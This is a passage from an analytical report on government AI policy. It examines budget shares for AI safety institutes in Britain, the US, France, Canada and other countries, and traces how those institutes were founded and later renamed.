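Liu and colleagues argue that the policies encouraged inventors to take on riskier projects, which reduced output at first but should bring benefits later. Novel patents, meaning those with no closely similar patent filed in the same year, were more likely both to receive no citations and to be among the most cited. After eight years, the number of breakthrough patents, the top 1 percent by citations, had recovered to above the comparison level. The researchers found no comparable decline in patents outside AI, so a general slump in innovation is a less likely explanation.

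The shift towards novel patents can hardly explain the whole 30 percent decline in average citations, though. The shift was small, and by the researchers' own figures, novel patents receive slightly more citations than others on average. They accept that there may be other causes, especially since novelty and output both fell in several European countries. Countries where the number of AI inventors was already falling were also more likely to adopt a policy, which weakens the argument that governments were not reacting to a slump.

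The study's main weakness as evidence on strategies since 2017 is that its patent filings end in 2019, which leaves at most two later years of data for any of them. The recovery after eight years can come only from countries that started in 2011, including the United States, where the researchers treat a robotics programme as the first AI policy. The policy records are also uncertain, because the paper gives their number as 120 in one place and 188 in another. The study is evidence against assuming that AI policies quickly produce more patents, but it can't show the long-run effects of strategies from the past decade.

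After governments introduced guidance and regulation, including ethical standards, inventors produced fewer patents, and a smaller share of those patents were novel. Liu and colleagues suspect that standardized guidance limited inventors' freedom to explore. But most of these policies were European, so anything else that held back European inventors could look like an effect of the rules. Patent data also don't measure the benefits of regulation. If a rule stopped a company from developing a dangerous product, the data would show only one fewer patent.

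### What a study of safety would need

None of these studies uses safety research, testing or oversight as its outcome. One likely reason is that patents and registered software have left public records for thousands of firms over many years, whereas governments publish little comparable information about safety work. A causal study would need a unit to observe, an outcome recorded regularly before and after a policy, and a believable comparison group. There are at least three possible designs:

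| Unit | Outcome | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who applied for a public safety grant | Safety papers and tests that other people use, per year | Applicants who narrowly missed the grant |
| Country | Frontier models that state employees examine before release, per year | Weighted average of countries without a testing body |
| Developer of frontier models | Serious faults that outsiders find soon after each release | Developers that give no state body access before release |

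A study of grants would be the easiest to do, but it would measure only the additional research they produced, not whether the state could do anything about a dangerous model.

The country design measures something closer to safety capacity but is statistically weak. Almost no country had examined any models before 2023, so an analyst couldn't use the earlier years to choose the weights. Countries can also share the work, and one that relies on a partner's tests would appear to have no capacity.

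Studying developers would come closest to showing whether testing makes models safer. But there are only a few developers, and those that agree to early access may already be more careful than the rest. Outsiders also look harder for faults in popular models, so an independent team would need to run the same tests on every release. If a testing institute could not examine every model in depth, it could choose some of the lower-risk ones at random for extra testing. Comparing these with those not chosen would give a better estimate than any of the three designs, but collecting enough releases would take years.

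## How much of the money went to safety

No statistical study has measured what AI policies did for safety, but budgets show how much governments were willing to spend on it. Where the figures allow a calculation, safety's share is usually a few percent or less. Britain is an exception, with 12 percent of its AI plan's funding going to its testing institute. France set aside 3.4 percent for evaluating models and their security, but had paid out none of it by mid-2025.

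### How to calculate the share

Safety's share of the money can depend more on the total used for comparison than on the safety budget itself. For fiscal 2026, the US Congress gave up to $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Congress set aside $1.85 billion for the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including at least $55 million for AI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which follows US spending bills. In July 2026, the government also pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly funded science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The centre's $10 million is 18 percent of the $55 million for AI, 0.5 percent of the agency's whole budget and 0.2 percent of the science pledge.

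Safety spending is usually most informative as a share of the budget of the strategy or programme that contains it. The United States has no such budget, so any American share needs a label naming the total used instead.

An analyst also has to compare money at the same stage. Dividing a promised safety budget by the money a government has actually paid out would make the share look too large. Sums that cover different periods have to be converted to yearly amounts first:

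annual share = (S ÷ nₛ) ÷ (B₁ ÷ n₁ + B₂ ÷ n₂ + …)

Here S is the safety money and nₛ is the number of years it covers. B₁, B₂ and so on are the amounts for every item in the strategy, including safety, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the number of years each covers. The formula assumes that the government spends each amount evenly over its period, which it rarely does, but it keeps a ten-year item from counting twice as much as a five-year item with the same yearly budget.

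Finally, the analyst must not count the same money twice, for example when an institute pays for a grant programme from a budget already included.

### France's unspent safety budget

The second phase of the French strategy is a good case because the Cour des comptes lists its budget line by line and at three stages. One line, for the evaluation and security of models, was for INESIA, the new safety institute. The narrow count in the table includes only this line, and the broad count adds the French contribution to the EU's four testing facilities for AI products.

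| Count | Programmed | Committed by June 2025 | Paid by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | €36.0 million (3.4%) | €0 | €0 |
| Broad | €43.4 million (4.1%) | €7.4 million (0.9%) | €5.8 million (2.0%) |
| Upper limit | €134.8 million (12.8%) | €87.3 million (10.5%) | €40.0 million (13.8%) |

The upper limit adds two items that only partly concern safety: DeepGreen, an open-source platform for trustworthy AI that runs inside devices, and a €73 million research programme that covers trustworthy AI, energy-saving AI and mathematics. The programme's planners hoped that the work on trust would help control the risk of runaway AI, so some of that work might belong in the narrow count. But much of the programme deals with other subjects, so the true broad share must be well below 12.8 percent.

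The title of a budget line can be a poor guide to how the money was spent. The state had paid out €95.3 million under the priority for "embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy" AI, a third of all payments in the second phase. More than half of the €95.3 million, €50 million, went to a European microelectronics project.

The zero in the narrow count may not support strong conclusions. The government first announced the safety line in January 2025, only five months before the auditors' cut-off date, and had not yet chosen an organization to manage the money. Safety does not seem to have been treated unusually badly, since other parts of the strategy were just as slow. The state announced €40 million for research chairs and €27 million for the use of generative AI in spring 2024, but had committed nothing to either by June 2025.

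The institute's members also have their own budgets. They are the computer science institute Inria, the national cybersecurity agency, the national measurement laboratory and a team of digital experts that supports regulators. INESIA brings them together without creating a new legal body, so they could have started testing before any of the €36 million arrived. The zero therefore shows only that no new money had reached the institute. Even so, the second phase had been under way for about two years before it had a budget line for evaluating advanced models.

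How much the state has paid since June 2025 is unknown. The safety budget line is part of France 2030, the investment plan that funds the whole second phase. Budget rapporteurs in the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, expected France 2030 to award new grants more slowly in 2026 but to pay out more. That would mainly help projects that already had a contract, and the safety institute did not have one in mid-2025.

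France also spends on AI outside the €1,055 million budget. By the end of 2024, the state had committed an estimated €3.4 billion to AI across France 2030. If it had committed the full €36 million by then, the narrow share of this larger total would have been about 1 percent.

### Canada before and after its safety institute

Standards, the only identifiable safety money in the second phase of Canada's strategy, made up 1.9 percent of the total. The periods given by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada make it possible to calculate a yearly share as well:

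| Item | Amount | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research chairs and academic training | C$208.0 million | 10 | C$20.8 million |
| Innovation clusters | C$125.0 million | 5 | C$25.0 million |
| Three AI institutes | C$60.0 million | 5 | C$12.0 million |
| Computing | C$40.0 million | 5 | C$8.0 million |
| Standards | C$8.6 million | 5 | C$1.7 million |
| All listed items | C$441.6 million | | C$67.5 million |

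The items add up to C$2.2 million less than the official total, which is too small a gap to matter here. Standards received about 2.5 percent of the yearly funding over the first five years. The standards funding ended in March 2026, while the funding for research chairs continues until 2031. Without the renewal that the government promised in its 2026 plan, the share for standards would have dropped to zero.

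Canada's 2024 federal budget included C$50 million over five years for a new safety institute, the first clear Canadian item in the narrow count. This was 2.1 percent of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. The same package included C$2 billion for computing, 40 times as much.

The 2026 plan includes C$50 million to expand the institute, less than 2.5 percent of the plan's total. Some measures in the plan were not new, so an analyst should check the budget documents before reporting that the institute has C$100 million.

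Canada's share thus stayed at around 2 percent from one package to the next, but in 2021 the money paid for work on written norms, and by 2024 it paid for a body that evaluates models. The broad count does not show most of this improvement.

### Britain's plans and a late top-up

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs Britain's AI Security Institute, publishes a separate budget for it. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, which comes to £240 million over those four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes this as part of £2 billion for carrying out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Highways Magazine gives the same four-year period for the £2 billion. Because both sums cover the same years, they can be compared directly, and the narrow share is 12 percent.

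That is several times the French or Canadian figure, but the £2 billion leaves out a lot of British spending on AI. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI over the same four years. Adding all of it would reduce the institute's share to 6.7 percent. Some of that money pays for work on DSIT's behalf and could overlap with the action plan, so the institute's share of the combined total probably lies between 6.7 percent and its share of the £2 billion.

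How the institute's budget was due to change may be more revealing than its share. The department's plans allow a direct comparison, since all the figures come from one table:

| Recipient | 2025–26 | 2029–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | £8,811 million | £9,986 million | +13% |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £184 million | £400 million | +117% |
| National Measurement System | £130 million | £145 million | +12% |
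| AI Security Institute | £66 million | £60 million | −9% |

DSIT says the institute's money would maintain its current operations. A flat budget of £60 million would buy a little less each year because prices and salaries rise. The government was giving the institute a large share of the AI plan's funding while intending to let it shrink slightly, even as the models it tests were becoming more capable.

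In October 2026, HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, announced an additional £120 million for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It gave no period for the spending, so the yearly increase is unknown. Over four years, the money would add £30 million a year to the planned £60 million, a 50% increase. Over two years, it would double the planned budget.

The size of the whole package is uncertain too. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) puts it at more than £600 million, while *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), published two days later, puts it at more than £700 million. The institute's share is therefore below 20 percent by the first figure and below 17 percent by the second.

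HM Treasury lists three other items under AI security: £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £60 million for a programme that uses AI to defend computer networks, and £70 million for a centre that searches for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. With the institute's funding, they total £415 million, almost 60 percent of a £700 million package. A minister could use this figure to argue that most of the money was for safety.

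These measures could limit the damage if somebody used an AI system to design a virus or attack a hospital's network. However, they do not help the state find out whether a particular model is dangerous, and they are not standards or research on trustworthy AI, so they belong in neither count. The biosecurity laboratory might eventually test what information models can provide about pathogens, and that part of its work would then belong in the narrow count. OpenAI and Anthropic are also offering the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits may well be useful, but they are not public money, and their value depends on the prices the companies charge.

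All the British figures so far are promises or plans. The department says that it may move money between years and programmes, and that its figures may not match what it spends. The institute's spending in 2025–26 is unknown.

### A ceiling in Washington

Congress required the agency to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for the centre, so the centre's share could be up to 18 percent. At about $1.30 to the pound, the British institute's planned budget for 2026–27 is almost eight times the American centre's $10 million maximum.

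Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. An authorization only sets the amount that Congress may provide, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thought $20 million was too little and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed.

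Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 budget when Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* appeared. A temporary funding law was due to expire on 11 December 2026. Doubling the centre's budget would require Congress to pass a new appropriation.

### Eight governments compared

The next table lists the British and American figures beside those of six other governments. The amounts are not directly comparable because they come from different stages and years.

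| Government | Safety money | Period | Stage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £240 million for the AI Security Institute | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Programmed | 12% of the AI action plan |
| UK, extra money | £120 million for the same institute | Unknown | Announced, October 2026 | Below 17% of a package of more than £700 million |
| US | Up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Fiscal 2026 | Programmed | At most 18% of the parent agency's AI money |
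| EU | €7.4 million for a research network on secure and safe AI | Unknown | Committed | About 0.5% of AI grants in 2021–22, for this item alone |
| India | 204.6 million rupees for safe and trusted AI | Five years from 2024 | Announced, with cabinet approval | 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre | Unknown | Announced, 2022 | Unknown |
| Australia | A$29.9 million for a safety institute | Unknown | Announced, 2025 | Unknown |
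| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

India publishes the clearest breakdown of its AI spending. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it divided 103.7 billion rupees among seven components and administrative costs. Computing received 45.6 billion rupees, or 44 percent. The component for safe and trusted AI gets about 41 million rupees a year, roughly half a million dollars. Much of that pays for tools and guidelines, so less than 0.2 percent of the budget goes to safety in the narrow sense.

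Singapore created its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made it the country's safety institute two years later. The S$50 million fits the broad count better than the narrow one because it predates that role and also covers subjects such as technology for protecting private data.

The European figure is the least complete. It covers only one research network and leaves out the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The office's spending in 2026 is unknown. The EU's testing facilities for products would add more than €100 million to the broad count, but that money may not belong in the same two-year total.

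An unknown figure for safety spending does not mean that a government spent nothing, especially in Japan and South Korea, which both have safety institutes. A government may include an institute's costs in the budget of a larger laboratory or agency. General AI spending is often not budgeted separately either. More than half of the governments that answered the budget question in the twelve-country audit had no defined AI budget.

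### Public grants for safety research

Some safety money goes to universities and other outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the British institute offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, enough for at least 25 projects. Topics include preventing the misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure. Because the institute runs the fund, adding the £5 million to its budget could count the money twice.

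In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Partners including companies and charities supplied some of its initial £15 million, so not all of it was British public spending.

Britain's largest public programme in this field is probably Safeguarded AI, for which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £59 million in 2024. Its researchers are looking for ways to guarantee mathematically what an AI system will do. The agency has its own budget, so the programme adds to Britain's safety capacity without changing the 12 percent share of the action plan. The £59 million is almost as much as the AI Security Institute was due to receive in a year.

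In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced a US$20 million programme for safe learning-based systems, with philanthropy providing a quarter of the money. France's research programme on trustworthy AI and the EU's network also support outside researchers, but often on questions closer to industrial reliability than to the dangers of frontier models.

Grants can help produce the people and methods a testing institute needs, and they let governments support unusual ideas without hiring permanent staff. They are less useful when a government needs an answer next month, because researchers with a three-year grant to study a general problem have no duty to examine a new model or advise a minister about it. A comparison should therefore list institutes and grants separately, even though the narrow count can include both.

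### Whether a low share means neglect

A state can spend a small share of its AI money on safety and still take testing seriously, mainly because computing centres cost so much. Suppose a government spends 20 million on testing and 80 million on everything else, a share of 20 percent. If it then builds a computing centre for 900 million, the share falls to 2 percent, although the testing budget hasn't changed. The testers might even benefit if they can use the new machines. The Cour des comptes cites both the training and the evaluation of large language models as reasons for the growing demand for the Jean Zay supercomputer.

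A share can also rise simply because the total shrinks. France's €36 million is 3.4 percent of the programmed money, but it would have been 2.4 percent of the €1.5 billion that the government announced in 2021.

Some relevant spending appears in other budgets. A cybersecurity agency may test models for hacking ability, and the military may not publish what it spends on examining systems it wants to buy. In France, the secretariat for defence and national security jointly leads the safety institute, so it could well fund some of the institute's work. Published shares are therefore best treated as lower limits for the state as a whole. But counting entire security budgets would be a mistake. France opened a €600 million military supercomputer in September 2025, and Britain is spending £130 million on AI for cyber defence, yet neither sum is much evidence of whether officials are examining frontier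 models.

AI companies also pay for safety work, which makes a small public budget easier to defend if it funds checks that companies would not carry out or would not report. But a company loses money if a bad result delays a product, so private spending can make models safer without giving the state its own way to check how safe they are.

These points make a small percentage weaker evidence of neglect. The absolute amounts are a stronger reason for concern. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the French government presented €109 billion in planned private investment, mostly for data centres. The €36 million for the safety institute is about 0.03 percent of that. Even French AI startups, which are small by international standards, raised almost €2 billion in 2024. In Britain, the credits that two companies offered a single laboratory are nominally worth more than the extra £120 million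 for the AI Security Institute.

Such comparisons somewhat exaggerate the problem, because most of the private money buys buildings, chips and electricity, and a state doesn't need to spend as much to inspect models as companies spend to build them. It needs enough to examine the most important models in time and to develop new tests as the models change.

By a rough estimate, a thorough examination of one model would cost £250,000 in staff, assuming it takes ten specialists two months and each specialist costs £150,000 a year. Thirty such examinations would cost £7.5 million. The British budget of £60 million could cover them and leave money for research, computing and the development of tests. The American maximum of $10 million, about £7.7 million, would only just cover them. India's component for safe and trusted AI would pay for one or two examinations a year at British salaries and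 more at Indian ones, but only if the ministry spent nothing on tools and guidelines.

The true cost could be several times higher. Testers may need months to build a realistic simulation of a company's network, and AI agents can work on a task for hours, which uses a lot of computing power. The assumed salary may also be too low to attract people whom AI companies want to hire. However, institutes can reduce costs by reusing their tests and sharing results with each other. DSIT (2026) says that the British institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has over 100 technical staff, so Britain, which has the largest known budget, has evidently used the money to build a working organization.

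By this standard, the yearly amounts (roughly £60 million in Britain and C$10 million in Canada) are more informative than the percentages (12 and 2 percent). The Canadian amount could pay for a small team of testers, but probably not one that examines every frontier model in depth. To defend its budget, a government could publish the number of models it expects to test, the staff and computing each test requires, and the cost of developing new tests. Judging from Obernolte's explanation for withdrawing his amendment, the House science committee had no such estimate when it voted on the centre's funding in June 2026.

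## Why governments created AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes receive most of the public money that clearly pays for testing advanced AI, and no government had one before November 2023. Although 68 countries had published AI strategies by the end of 2022, the record suggests that national strategies played little direct part in creating the institutes in Britain, the United States, France and Canada. Governments there acted after ChatGPT changed their view of the technology, and international summits gave them a model to copy and an occasion to announce their institutes. The strategies helped mainly by funding researchers and laboratories that the institutes could later use.

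### Four explanations

Process tracing is a method for explaining a particular event, such as the founding of an institute, when there are too few cases for statistics. A researcher lists the rival explanations, works out what dated records should show if each were true, and checks the records.

If governments planned the institutes in their national strategies, those earlier documents should describe such a body, or at least the job of testing advanced models, and strategy money should have paid for it. If ChatGPT forced governments to act, they should have done little before its release in November 2022 and then moved at about the same time, regardless of their strategies. If the idea spread through summit diplomacy, announcements should cluster around summits, and the institutes should resemble each other. If legislation required the institutes, a law should come before each of them.

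Evidence counts most when only one explanation predicts it. A minister's mention of ChatGPT in 2023 is weak evidence, because almost everyone who spoke about AI that year mentioned it. Several explanations can each be partly right, since one event may lead a government to act while another determines what it creates.

### The sequence

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Britain publishes its AI strategy |
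| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Britain gives £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 26 October 2023 | The British prime minister announces a safety institute |
| 1 November 2023 | The US announces its own institute |
| 2 November 2023 | Britain launches its institute at the Bletchley Park summit |
| April 2024 | Canada announces an institute |
| May 2024 | Governments launch a network of institutes at the Seoul summit |
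| November 2024 | Canada launches its institute, and the network meets for the first time |
| January 2025 | France creates its institute, INESIA |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The US renames its institute |
| December 2025 | The network changes its name |

Sources disagree on some dates, partly because they count different events as an institute's founding. *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, from the central banking think tank OMFIF, dates the British institute to April 2023, when the taskforce received its funding, and the American one to February 2024, probably because the Commerce Department named its leaders then. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) wrongly dates the British renaming to January 2025. The government's announcement is dated 14 February, and the AI plan it published that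 January still used the old name.

### Britain changes the purpose of a taskforce

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* promised to coordinate the assessment of long-term AI risks, partly by evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. It also promised work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to anticipate catastrophic risks. A testing institute would have been a sensible way to keep these promises, but the strategy's list of actions on governing AI does not include one.

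The UK institute grew out of a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Ministers announced the taskforce in March 2023 in an update of their foreign and security policy, not in an AI strategy. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the £100 million was for infrastructure and public procurement. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own capability in these models and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They presented safety largely as a way to give businesses and the public enough confidence to adopt the technology. If the taskforce had kept to this plan, most of its money would have counted as industrial policy.

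In June, the UK government shifted the taskforce's emphasis, making safety research a key focus for the months before the first global AI safety summit, which Britain was to host (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). By then, AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The prime minister announced the institute on 26 October, and the government launched it a week later, on the last day of the summit, according to the technology secretary's letter to a House of Lords committee (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reports that the safety research moved to the institute, while the work on public-sector uses and national capability stayed in the ministry.

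The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of the institutes well. Within weeks, the AI Council, an independent group that advised the UK government, sent ministers a memo urging quick action on large language models. In her foreword to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Her Labour successor, Peter Kyle, gave a similar account 15 months later in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and added the Chinese company DeepSeek as a second surprise. Both accounts are justifications after the fact, but the ministers came from rival parties, and the dates fit.

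The shock of ChatGPT does not explain why Britain ended up with a testing institute, because the government first responded by promoting the use of such models. The AI safety summit is a better explanation, since a government about to host world leaders had an obvious reason to have something to show them. But the British government had called the summit itself, so this pressure did not come from outside. The public warnings that leading AI researchers issued that spring may have led it both to call the summit and to create the institute.

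### An American institute without an act of Congress

The United States had come closest to planning such work in law, but the 2020 act that required a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not call for a body to test frontier models. NIST (2023) describes the U.S. AI safety institute as part of its response to President Joe Biden's new executive order, and says the institute would build on existing work, including the framework. The order told NIST to develop benchmarks for AI capabilities and create test environments, among other things. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, also from NIST, says the agency established the institute at Biden's direction.

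President Joe Biden's executive order bound federal agencies as a law would, but Congress itself acted on the US AI Safety Institute only later. It provided the first $10 million in its spending law for fiscal 2024, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. In July and October 2024, AI companies signed letters asking Congress to authorize the institute, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that signed the October letter. A bill that Roll Call covered in June 2026 would still have been the first law to establish the institute. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute continued to operate.

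There is clearer evidence that summit diplomacy played a part. The US Commerce Department announced its institute on 1 November 2023, six days after the British announcement, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, took part in the British summit. Six days is hardly enough time to design an institute from nothing, so American officials had probably been preparing already, but the identical name suggests that the two governments coordinated or that one copied the other.

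### France and Canada follow

Neither the 2018 nor the 2021 phase of the French strategy included a safety institute. In May 2024, the national measurement laboratory and the computer science institute Inria announced a joint programme to develop tests for general-purpose models. France also joined the international network before it had an institute. In October 2024, CSIS thought the French government might announce one at the Paris summit the following February. The government created INESIA shortly before the summit.

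Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, welcomed the British institute at its launch and looked forward to working with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Canada announced its own institute in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. OMFIF writes that it would work under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, but that does not mean anyone had planned it in 2017 or 2021.

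| Country | Did the earlier strategy foresee a testing body? | Did strategy money pay for it at first? | Nearest summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No, but it promised to assess long-term risks | No, the money came from the 2023 taskforce | Bletchley Park, the same day as the launch |
| US | No, but the 2020 act ordered a risk framework | No, the money came from the agency's annual budget | Bletchley Park, the same day as the announcement |
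| France | No | Partly, through a line that officials added in January 2025 | Paris, shortly afterwards |
| Canada | No | No, the money was new in the 2024 federal budget | Seoul, a month after the announcement |

Of the four, only France meant strategy money for its institute from the start. Even there, the strategy was a source of money and not a plan for the institute, since officials added the item more than three years after announcing the second phase.

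### How far the summits explain the spread

*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarizes a study by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest that calls the British, American and Japanese institutes a "first wave". All three were government bodies with technical staff, a focus on safety, and little or no regulatory power. The study found that governments had never before adopted such a similar model for governing AI. The OECD describes the British institute as the model for later ones.

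Governments might have created similar institutes without copying each other, since they all faced the same few companies and the same lack of expertise. The timing is harder to explain as a series of independent decisions. Britain, South Korea and France each announced an institute shortly before or during a summit it hosted, and France joined a network of institutes before it had its own.

Germany shows that a national strategy, the arrival of ChatGPT and an invitation to the summits were not enough to produce a national institute. Its strategy dated from 2018, and its government responded to the launch of the British institute by saying that it looked forward to exploring cooperation. Germany and Italy both signed the network's founding statement in Seoul, but neither was among the ten initial members, and Kenya became the tenth member. German officials may have thought that the EU's AI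 Office made a national institute unnecessary, but France, also an EU member, created one anyway.

The AI Office also fits the legislative explanation best. The EU's AI Act gave it legal tasks with deadlines, such as having codes of practice for developers of the most capable models ready by 2 May 2025. None of the four national institutes began with a comparable law. The UK government said in its institute's founding document that the institute was not a regulator, would not decide whether models could be released, and would exchange information with companies voluntarily.

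### The case for indirect credit

The strategies may still have made the institutes possible. A government can announce an institute within a week, but training its staff takes years. The best example is Canada, where CIFAR, which has run the strategy's research chairs since 2017, now also runs a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Canada did not need a new organization to find and fund the programme's scientists.

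The official evaluation, which credits stable funding with letting chair holders turn to safety, also supports this argument with survey results. Of the chair holders who answered the survey by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 65 percent said that CIFAR's networks or programmes had influenced the direction of their research. This suggests that CIFAR could steer a good number of scientists towards safety if it wanted to.

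Other countries also drew on earlier investments. France could build INESIA out of existing organizations such as Inria. The British institute received priority access to new public supercomputers. The British government also chose Yoshua Bengio, who had founded the Montreal institute that Canada's strategy funds, to chair an international report on the risks of advanced AI. The British institute housed the staff who supported him.

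In Britain, some of the advice also came from the AI Council, which had been given a role in carrying out the 2021 strategy by the strategy itself. In April 2023, six months before the prime minister announced the institute, a subgroup of the council asked for a "proving ground" to test what foundation models could and could not do (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023, *The UK foundation models opportunity*). This was the first of seven functions it listed, but the other six included economic growth and the promotion of AI, so the advice fits the original taskforce at least as well as the institute.

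Some of these resources would have existed without the strategies. Inria is decades older than France's AI strategy, and Bengio was already famous in 2017. More seriously, the researchers whom governments trained also went to companies, including those whose models the institutes now test. In the Canadian survey, 48 percent of chair holders had worked with the private sector, and 19 percent said their research had led to new companies, 18 in total. Only 9 percent said their work had security applications, and safety was not a separate category in the published list. The Canadian evaluation also reports that many AI firms sell their intellectual property or move abroad, and that American companies are the main buyers.

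A strategy that trains AI researchers can therefore speed up the technology as well as the effort to test it. It still deserves some credit, because an institute needs far fewer specialists than the industry does, and some of those who join companies work on safety there. A count of graduates is not enough to judge how much credit, because an evaluator would also need to know where the institutes' employees trained, who paid for it, and how many people with the same training went to frontier developers instead.

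### What the new names changed

The British institute started with a wide mandate. In 2023 the UK government listed four areas for the institute's first tests: dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. The effects on society included bias, discrimination and damage to democracy.

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also added a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. Yet the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change,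 and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The institute could leave out bias without changing its work only if it had never done much about bias.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He said the country could not ignore risks that came from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from.

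Some observers thought the change was larger. The trade publication eWeek concluded that Britain was putting national security ahead of wider harms to society, which fairly describes the new priorities. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting security threats and crime. That overstates the change, because the institute had never mainly built AI systems and loss of control remained on its agenda. With the renaming, the institute dropped work that belongs in the broad count of safety capacity but kept most of the work in the narrow count.

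The American change was more political. The institute's original mandate included reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). In June 2025, the Trump administration announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

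The new centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for adversary countries using AI for malign influence (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It would stay within the standards agency and be the main government contact for companies that wanted testing (NIST, 2025). Its scope depends largely on how officials interpret "demonstrable". AI-assisted cyberattacks are easy to demonstrate, but the risk of a model escaping human control might not be demonstrable until it is too late to prevent.

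Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, argues that the US government turned away from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, sees the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped lead the campaign for Congress to authorize the institute and so had a reason to stress continuity. The record partly supports both views. The centre kept the task of testing models for national security risks but lost the work on discrimination, and the government now presented it as a service to industry.

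The international network changed in a similar direction. In their founding statement, its members had set few specific goals and mentioned only that they might coordinate research, share information or develop tests together. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name and emphasizing testing methods. This narrower purpose was easier to reconcile with the new American policy, and members can still use the same methods to look for dangerous capabilities.

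By November 2026 the American body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that it had no permanent leader. Ministers and presidents had created these institutes quickly by not waiting for legislation, which also allowed their successors to change the mandates with a speech or a press statement.

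## What the AI safety institutes can do and have done

By late 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute could examine the most capable AI models in depth, and developers had strengthened their safeguards after its tests. But it could not make a company hand over a model, and nobody had to act on its findings. The American centre had no more formal power than the British institute, but the US government could put far more pressure on the companies. There is much less public evidence about what institutes in other countries have tested.

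### Britain and the United States

| Question | Britain's AI Security Institute | The American centre |
|---|---|---|
| How many technical staff? | More than 100 | Unknown |
| How much computing power? | Priority access to public supercomputers, amount unknown | Unknown |
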